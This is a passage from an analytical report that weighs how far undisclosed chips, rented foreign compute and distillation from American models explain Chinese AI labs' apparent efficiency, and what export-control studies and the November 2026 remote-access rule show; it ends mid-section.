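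*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arrived at a House committee interview on 1 December with a statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day, according to the committee's senior Democrat, he had agreed that someone had diverted some Nvidia chips there.

Two days later he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

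As a separate check, trade records show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) also found sellers inside China advertising openly, with 132 listings on three online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers the sellers' figures unreliable.

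None of this shows that any particular lab benefited. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes were among the likely buyers of restricted chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Remote access, which was generally legal until November 2026, is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's estimate. The estimate starts with known data centers, the largest of which is one ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and then applies a multiplier to account for those nobody has found.

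According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Unemployment Labs, about 36,000 Blackwell chips, costing over $2.5 billion, were on their way to Malaysian data centers for ByteDance. That is around 12 times the number Moonshot would have needed for K3's final run.

The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to keep Chinese labs from using rented chips overseas for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason for doubt. During training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so it matters little whether the engineers are in Singapore or Beijing. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

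Companies can also own chips through businesses outside China. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Some companies of this kind leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Neither finding proves that a Chinese lab used the chips.

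### How an undercount changes the result

The earlier formula for relative efficiency divides the leaders' compute by the follower's. If the follower had three times as much compute as outsiders assumed, its relative efficiency is a third of what they estimated.

If a lab is seven months behind the leaders and seems to have a tenth of their compute, the formula makes it 2.2 times as efficient as they are. If it actually has three tenths of their compute, the figure falls to 0.7, meaning the lab is less efficient than the leaders. V4 Pro is eight months behind with a reported twentieth of the leaders' compute, and tripling that compute estimate lowers its figure from 3.5 to 1.2.

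An error of this size is quite possible. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek had 24,500 H100-equivalents around the time of R1. Someone who mistook the V3 cluster for the whole fleet would count only 2,048 H800s, about a twelfth as many. For China as a whole, someone who counted only lawful purchases and Chinese chips would miss about half of ChinaTalk's total.

Undisclosed chips also weaken the case that labor replaced compute. In the earlier example, a lab with a tenth of its rival's experiment compute needs 10 times the labor to keep up when σ = 1. If undisclosed chips bring it to three tenths, it needs only 3.3 times the labor. At σ = 0.5, the same change raises the ceiling on the lab's output from 20% of its rival's to 60%.

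The error matters much less for V3's design. Several independent calculations support the reported size of V3's final run. DeepSeek's other chips don't change that figure, but they do change how many experiments DeepSeek could run beforehand. With 10,000 H800s, DeepSeek would have had about 88 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run would have used only 3% of them.

Errors can also make a lab look less efficient than it is. If most of DeepSeek's chips arrived in spring 2026, they came too late to help with V4, and counting all 20,000 would overstate the compute behind it. So would counting chips that High-Flyer used for trading. American labs' compute is uncertain too, and if outsiders underestimate it, Chinese labs are more efficient relative to American ones than they appear.

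### Signs that the shortage was real

Even by generous estimates, China is far behind. ChinaTalk's total for China is about a seventh of the world's AI compute, and many companies share it. Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is about equal to what one American lab, xAI, had.

DeepSeek's caps on free use and the high black-market prices for servers also point to a real shortage. A company with plenty of Nvidia chips would have little commercial reason to adapt its models to Huawei chips, which are much weaker for training, although pressure from Beijing may partly explain the adaptation.

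Model sizes are also consistent with a shortage. According to the minutes described by Zhang, Liang said the largest AI models use roughly 800 billion parameters at a time, while the most advanced Chinese ones use tens of billions. Moonshot's K3, released later, uses 104 billion.

Smuggled chips are also worth less than the same chips in an American data center, because Nvidia won't repair them. Some labs seem to have had no Blackwells. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could check from Alibaba, Z.AI, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the older Hopper generation. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, so a lab could apparently stay fairly close without the newest chips. But the method can't distinguish a lawfully bought H800 from a smuggled H100, or show how many of either Z.AI had.

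## Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese labs can also benefit from American chips without owning or renting any. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger model, the "teacher". The developer only has to send the teacher questions and keep the answers, and doesn't need to know how the teacher works.

The term originally had a narrower meaning. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, it comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training minimizes

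loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

summed over all tokens. The student therefore also learns which other tokens would have been reasonable. An outside customer usually sees only the token that the teacher produced, v*, so the loss becomes −ln q(v*). This is the same calculation as in ordinary training on human text, and Interconnects suggests calling the practice training on synthetic data.

### Why the two groups are not separate

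A natural experiment works only if the group that loses something can't get it from the group that keeps it. In the earlier example, if the labs cut off by the storm spent the year training on answers from the other labs' models, their models might turn out almost as good. That wouldn't show that data centers are unimportant, because the answers came from data centers that were still running.

When Chinese labs train on the outputs of Claude or GPT, their models partly reflect computation that Anthropic or OpenAI paid for, on chips that the controls were meant to keep out of China. If the controls had applied to American labs too, these Chinese models would probably have been worse.

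Distillation could also help explain why the capability lag has stayed so short. A lab usually has to wait for the teacher model's release, then collect its outputs, train on them and test the result. How long this takes depends partly on how fast the lab works, as well as on its compute. As the American advantage in compute grew from threefold to eightfold, better teacher models could have helped Chinese labs stay close. Their own researchers may therefore not be responsible for the apparent rise in the labs' efficiency over that period.

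### How copying ideas differs

Copying a published idea is also a spillover, since one lab pays for the research and another uses it. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI notes that some used several times less training compute. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Just knowing that a method works can save a lab many failed experiments.

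But a lab that copies a method still has to train its model on its own chips. Copying all its rivals' ideas would only make its algorithms as good as theirs, for a relative efficiency of 1. To get above 1, it would need something more, such as its own inventions or distillation, which can help because a student model may reach a given score with less compute than the teacher's developer would need using the same algorithms. Copied ideas alone therefore can't explain estimates that Chinese labs are two to four times as efficient as American ones.

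Copying can fall short, as it did when an academic team tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2. By Epoch AI's estimates, the team used about half as much compute as Google DeepMind, but its system scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient.

Model outputs also flow from Chinese labs to American ones. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Kimi is an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs. Still, a lab gains less from distilling a model weaker than its own, so distillation mostly helps the labs that are behind.

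### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration of training one model on another's outputs when it used R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Epoch AI puts the training data at 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
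| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Scores fall as the student models get smaller, but much faster on some tests than on others. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only about 70% as high on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student still scored fairly well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

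The estimated compute saving from distillation depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The MATH result is weak evidence about general ability, since even small student models get most of the problems right.

Training on the teacher's answers takes very little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through 4 billion tokens with the largest student takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used for R1. This excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pretrain the students. Distillation can add reasoning to a capable model with little extra compute, but someone still has to pretrain that model.

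Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 used roughly a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Another lab that distilled from a stronger model might achieve a larger one.

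A third comparison is between OpenAI's "mini" models and the full models from which OpenAI distilled them. The mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI thinks this comparison makes the small models look better than they are, since they do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

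These examples use different measures, and reductions in parameters or tokens translate only roughly into savings in compute. Epoch AI cautiously concludes from limited evidence that distillation can save compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

### The companies' allegations

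OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1. In a letter to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American labs, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Mahmood dates the letter to 12 February 2026 in written testimony to the same committee.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

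| Lab | Exchanges | What they targeted | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe replies | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's total is less than half of what it used to distill R1 into the Qwen models, while MiniMax's is more than 30 times that amount. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and Epoch AI agrees. Even MiniMax's total is less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to pretrain K2. If these numbers are about right, Claude's outputs could have improved how the Chinese models reason and write code but could not have replaced pretraining.

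Anthropic counted only what it detected on its own service, so the labs may have collected much more, including from other companies. Google separately reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

The evidence against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic says it detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that the timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is accurate, MiniMax valued training on the outputs of the best available model. But Anthropic could observe only the requests and answers, so it could not measure how much they improved MiniMax's model.

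In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global.

### The US government's allegations

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He also conceded in his memo that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

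On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the "critical core" of their AI development rather than a supplement to it.

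The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the amount of data a lab collects doesn't show how much the data improved its models. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which isn't distillation.

The U.S. agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the "true cost" of data obtained through distillation. The figure does omit that cost, but DeepSeek would have paid little for the outputs themselves. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000, or less than 2% of $5.6 million. The much larger omission would be what American companies spent to build the models that produced the outputs. The agencies don't estimate either cost, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale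 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they didn't present independent accounts.

The agencies also list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released both models. The agencies may be referring to updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. In that case, the allegation about those eight models doesn't apply to the training run that cost $5.6 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used in that run.

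The agencies also allege that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable 5's outputs could only have affected a late stage of training. They may have improved K3's scores, but they can't account for most of what the model learned.

### Denials and interests

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's AI progress to "scientific and technological self-reliance", Osmonbekov reported. The Chinese embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis interpreting the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about Chinese AI, especially open models.

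None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not claim that it had directed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to gain from these accusations. They compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the allegations to argue for export controls. It writes that people wrongly take Chinese labs' progress as proof that innovation can get around the controls, and that much of this progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

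Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit that too. This is only partly convincing, because training on a few billion tokens of answers takes little compute, as the Qwen example shows. The better argument is that a lab needs many chips to build a base model that can learn from those answers, and to continue training afterward.

American labs themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organizations for training on copyrighted material, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The lawsuits affect how much sympathy the labs deserve, but not whether the 16 million exchanges took place.

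Some American companies object to restrictions on distillation. On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face published a letter in which they defended distillation as an essential technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorized data collection. These companies have a stake in the issue too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many AI developers as possible, and Meta released an open model in August that it had trained partly by distillation.

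Several Chinese labs probably collected the outputs of American models on a large scale, because more than one company reported it and Anthropic's account is specific. There is far less evidence about how much this improved their models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from the outside.

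### What distillation can't replace

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a technical blog post, argues that distillation is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. According to the post, frontier models' outputs are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, especially if developers add them before the main training ends, but losing them wouldn't slow Chinese labs much. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback that would hurt start-ups more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

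One reason is that imitation doesn't prepare a model well for long tasks. The teacher's answers show what to do in situations the teacher reached, but the student will make different mistakes and end up in situations it has never seen. If it has a 1% chance at each step of making an error it can't recover from, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. With reinforcement learning, the model can learn from its own mistakes.

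For this reason, Epoch AI expects compute-poor labs to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning. This requires environments in which a model can practice and chips to generate and score many attempts. Training on the outputs of American models can give a model a better starting point, but the lab still needs the environments and chips.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides the scores that reinforcement learning needs. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but grading an essay requires a person or a capable model. Anthropic also says that labs used its models to generate large numbers of practice tasks.

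Training on a teacher model's outputs can save labor as well as compute. Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that data labeling occupied half of DeepSeek's core researchers, and American models could do some of that work. But if DeepSeek had been getting all the examples it needed from them, it would have had little reason to assign so many people to labeling. This is some evidence against the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy.

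Distillation also can't explain the engineering described earlier. DeepSeek's researchers couldn't learn from Claude's answers how to build latent attention or train in 8-bit arithmetic, so they had to work out these methods through their own experiments or from other people's papers. These methods reduce the number of operations per token, while distillation raises a model's performance for a given number of operations. V3's design therefore explains why its final run needed so little computation per token, but distillation might explain part of its scores.

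A model's text can contain clues about which other model's outputs it was trained on, because models overuse different words and phrases. Epoch AI says that an analysis of this kind could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but it isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

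The source of the model outputs a lab trains on is getting harder to trace. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a lab doesn't need access to Claude or GPT. A Chinese lab that trains on the outputs of another Chinese lab's model may still benefit indirectly from American compute if that model was distilled from an American one.

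### How much of the apparent efficiency it explains

No one has published a test that trains the same Chinese frontier model with and without American outputs, so any estimate of their effect has to be indirect. By the earlier comparisons, Chinese labs were 2.2 times as efficient as the leaders in the main example and up to about 4 times as efficient in others. Dividing these figures by the factor by which American outputs reduced the compute needed gives the efficiency advantage due to other causes.

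Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving compares training with a teacher to training without one, so it overstates the advantage Chinese labs get from American models. American labs also distill their own models, and some of their teachers may be stronger than anything they have released. If distillation saves a Chinese lab a factor of four and an American lab a factor of two, the Chinese lab's net advantage is only twofold. Without American models, Chinese labs could also have used their own models as teachers and kept part of the benefit.

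In the table below, the percentages are the share of the apparent advantage that distillation would explain. They use logarithms because these factors multiply.

| Net saving from American outputs | Efficiency left if the estimate was 2.2 | Efficiency left if the estimate was 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 (33% explained) | 3.1 (19%) |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 (51%) | 2.7 (29%) |
| 2 times | 1.1 (88%) | 2.0 (50%) |
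| 3 times | 0.7 (more than all) | 1.3 (79%) |

Distillation seems most likely to give a net saving of 1.5 to 2 times, which would explain roughly half of the apparent advantage. This estimate is a judgment, and the evidence is compatible with any share from a fifth to all of it. The share probably also differs between labs. Anthropic's figures imply that MiniMax collected almost 90 times as much from Claude as DeepSeek did, although DeepSeek may have relied more on other models.

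Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than in general. If so, distillation would explain more of a Chinese lab's apparent efficiency on those benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks, which makes its overall contribution harder to estimate.

Distillation would matter even more if a lab also had undisclosed chips. If the lab had 1.5 times as much compute as outsiders assumed, and training on American outputs cut the compute it needed by another factor of 1.5, together these would account for an apparent efficiency advantage of 2.2 times. The lab's own methods would then be about as efficient as the leaders', and it could have reached that level by copying published ideas.

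## What happened when access to chips or models changed

Following one lab through a change in its access to compute can be more informative than comparing different labs at a single moment. Outsiders have to guess how many hidden chips a lab has, how much it uses other models' outputs and how good its staff are, but much of this stays the same before and after the change. Such changes also provide evidence about the popular claim that chip controls made Chinese labs efficient.

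### Did scarcity cause the efficiency gains?

A Brookings article argued in January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's success shook the stock market, that a company that can always add chips is under less pressure to use them well. It said DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't get ahead by adding more of the best hardware, so they looked for cheaper ways to train, and it concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation." Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) made a similar argument. It accepted that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but credited DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data.

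RAND replied that labs with plenty of chips keep cutting costs too. It estimated that, over the long run, the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, so on that trend V3 should have needed about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute to match it. V3 used almost exactly that much, by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat the trend, but by much less than comparing V3's $5.6 million with American budgets suggests.

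Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3's training cost was at best in line with the industry trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind American models developed a year earlier, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would have been normal. One of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei was arguing for stricter controls on a competitor, and outsiders can't check what Claude cost. His basic point still holds, because if every lab's costs are falling fast, a low training cost isn't evidence that a chip shortage caused it.

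Neither reply proves that scarcity had no effect. Without the controls, DeepSeek might have spent its time on bigger models and fallen behind the trend in efficiency. Testing this would require comparing similar labs that lost different amounts of compute. If scarcity drove the gains, the labs that lost more should have improved their efficiency faster, and the speedup should have started only after the shortage began.

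DeepSeek's engineers may have learned to save compute before there was any shortage. The company introduced latent attention in the first half of 2024, when, by Liang Wenfeng's account, anyone there could use the training cluster without approval. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told Congress that some of DeepSeek's methods show the influence of High-Flyer, its hedge-fund parent. Algorithmic trading firms often research unorthodox ways to make their data centers faster.

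RAND also argues that if less compute produced better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. That doesn't follow, because a shortage could make researchers more efficient and still leave their models worse. But RAND is right that a shortage limits the experiments researchers need to find better methods, so the net effect of a shortage could be positive or negative.

The best evidence for the Brookings view is still Jin and colleagues' finding that Chinese research shifted toward compute-saving methods after 2022. But a lab can make this shift without becoming more inventive overall, for example by moving ten people from building larger models to reducing the compute that existing ones need.

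### Export controls with a comparison group

All Chinese labs faced the chip controls, but an earlier American export control left out some Chinese companies almost by accident. In July 2006 the US government published a draft rule restricting exports to China of 77 categories of product with both civilian and military uses. Officials reviewed the list after public objections and dropped 18 categories, leaving 59 in the final rule issued in June 2007.

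*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows about 10,000 Chinese firms. Some had imported restricted products before 2007, and the rest, which had imported only the dropped products, serve as the comparison group. Like Jin and colleagues' study of code projects, the paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. The calculation also adjusts for lasting differences between firms, local conditions in each year, and how fast each firm was growing and innovating beforehand.

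Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms imported 89.5% less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55.4% less from the world as a whole, so other countries made up only part of the loss. The firms responded by doing more research.

| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications related to controlled technologies | +65.1% |
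| Patent applications on other subjects | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The number of patents later granted also rose, so the firms were probably not just copying foreign technology. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their related patent applications, but from a tiny base, so the increase was only about 0.07 applications per firm per year.

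Some of these results are less certain than others. Officials had dropped products partly because they mattered less to the military or were easy to buy elsewhere, so the firms that imported them may have differed from the affected firms. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the increases in patents and inventors remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The year-by-year estimates also don't show a large rise in inventors.

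This is the strongest evidence that an export control can increase innovation in the country it targets, but it applies poorly to AI labs. The firms in the study lost parts and machines that they used for production, and their researchers could carry on as before. AI labs use chips for both research and products. The chip controls therefore give labs a reason to do more research, as the 2007 rule did for the firms, but also take away some of the equipment they need for it. Patents also measure how much the firms tried to invent, and their slightly lower sales suggest that the new inventions hadn't fully made up for what they lost.

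Studies of the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology, have produced conflicting results. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) matched Chinese firms on the list with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. After listing, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison firms. The gap was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later patents cite them, so quality seems to have fallen too.

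Almost all the damage was at firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such ties didn't file fewer patents, and by some measures filed more. The firms with the largest stocks of good patents also lost less. Cao and colleagues conclude that listing hurts firms mainly by cutting off collaboration. DeepSeek seems well protected from that, because its young staff trained largely in China, but a chip shortage could still hurt it.

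*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that revenue fell by 58%, assets by 36% and employment by 33% at Chinese firms listed under U.S. export controls, relative to similar unlisted firms. There was no clear sign that the listed firms were closer to bankruptcy. If they replaced American technology with people, the effect was too small to stop their workforce from shrinking. But the employment figure covers all staff, not just researchers, and only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data for the analysis. The paper also cites four studies that found more innovation after listing, so the result in *Technological Decoupling* isn't settled.

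The US government added Z.AI, one of the labs in this debate, to the Entity List in January 2025. Z.AI has kept releasing competitive models, which fits the finding that strong innovators suffer less, but one company is weak evidence.

Only one of these studies covers the recent semiconductor controls, and it measures trade, not innovation. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compares monthly exports of restricted and unrestricted products between 2017 and 2024. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4% to 7% would have. The study's product categories include many ordinary chips that remained legal to export, and Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so China's supply of AI chips may have fallen by much more.

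Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other countries rose by 66.2%, or roughly $11 billion a year. Chinese industry was responding to the chip shortage partly by buying the machinery to make its own chips. If the resulting factories eventually supply the labs, domestic chips will have replaced imported ones, and the labs' later success won't show that research labor replaced compute.

### The H20 restriction and the missing R2

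In April 2025, Washington began requiring export licenses for Nvidia's H20, the first sudden change in chip access of the DeepSeek era. The restrictions also covered AMD's MI308, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). Press reports had suggested that DeepSeek would release R2, the successor to R1, by about May. DeepSeek instead released an update to R1 that month, and its next major generation, V4, didn't appear until April 2026.

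News reports from 2025 mostly attributed the delay of DeepSeek's R2 model to causes other than the H20 shortage. In June, The Information reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance. It mentioned the shortage as a problem for the cloud companies that would serve the model. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and that the attempt had failed. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for serving. The *Financial Times* also reported that data labeling had taken longer than expected. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources.

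The H20 was mainly a chip for serving users, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes it as better than the H100 for some of that work. DeepSeek still had its H800s for training. Losing the H20 could have slowed the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model generates a lot of text, but it probably wasn't what delayed R2.

DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei chips is more useful evidence about substitution. Huawei reportedly sent engineers to help, which gave the project more skilled labor than DeepSeek could supply alone, but the teams still couldn't complete a successful training run in the time they had. About a year later, Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Engineers can apparently make up for difficult hardware, but this takes longer than a product schedule allows. That agrees with the general finding that inputs are easier to replace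 over longer periods.

### The November 2026 rule

By 2026 the largest remaining gap in the controls was the rental of chips abroad. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licenses to obtain advanced chips, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese lab could still rent the same chips from someone else's data center.

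On 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that it said would keep companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. It also requires licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

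The licensing threshold is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news article that cites a law firm. DeepSeek-V3's training run would take about five months on 750 H100s. A run the size of Kimi K3's would take more than three years on the same chips at 30% of their theoretical 16-bit speed. An unlicensed data center below the threshold could therefore run many experiments, including most of those in Barnett's catalogue, but could not complete a frontier training run in a reasonable time.

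The rule seems to have affected the rental market quickly. Within a week, data centers in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to a headline in The Business Times.

### The delays reported in November

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story published on 26 November, describes the effects on two labs. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month, but two people familiar with the matter said it had fallen behind schedule. One said that Z.AI now hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

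Moonshot AI is more exposed because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. It expected the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. KIberblick, citing The Information, also reports that Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial for developing K3.

DeepSeek's difficulties were in serving users. According to Lim, it capped free use, cut off long conversations, and limited how much text non-paying users could enter. V4's designers had worked hard to reduce the compute needed to process long texts, so even with very good engineering, DeepSeek had more demand than it could serve.

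It isn't clear that the new rule caused these limits. Z.AI had already been forced to impose a cap after releasing GLM-4.7 in December 2025, according to the Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*. A lab with a popular product can run short of chips without any change in policy. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the labs with stalled models, but the Reuters story describes delays only at Z.AI and Moonshot.

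Very little of the reported slowdown had happened yet. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule was a week old, and the source who explained that delay attributed it at least partly to better defenses against distillation. The rule's effect on GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's longer interval were both forecasts, and the Moonshot forecast applied only if the company lost all its overseas compute. All the sources who described the delays were anonymous. People inside a lab know its plans best, but they may prefer to blame Washington for a project that was going badly anyway.

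### What a doubled release interval would show

If the forecasts come true, labs with roughly fixed teams will slow down after losing compute. That would suggest that their staff couldn't readily replace it in the short run, but how strongly depends on how much a lab slows down for a given loss. Some slowdown should happen whatever the elasticity of substitution is. In the earlier example of a tenfold cut, output fell by more than half even at σ = 2 when the lab added no labor.

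Suppose that labor and compute have equal weight, as in that example, and that the time between major releases doubles when research output halves. If the lab's staff stays the same, its interval will double at these levels of remaining compute:

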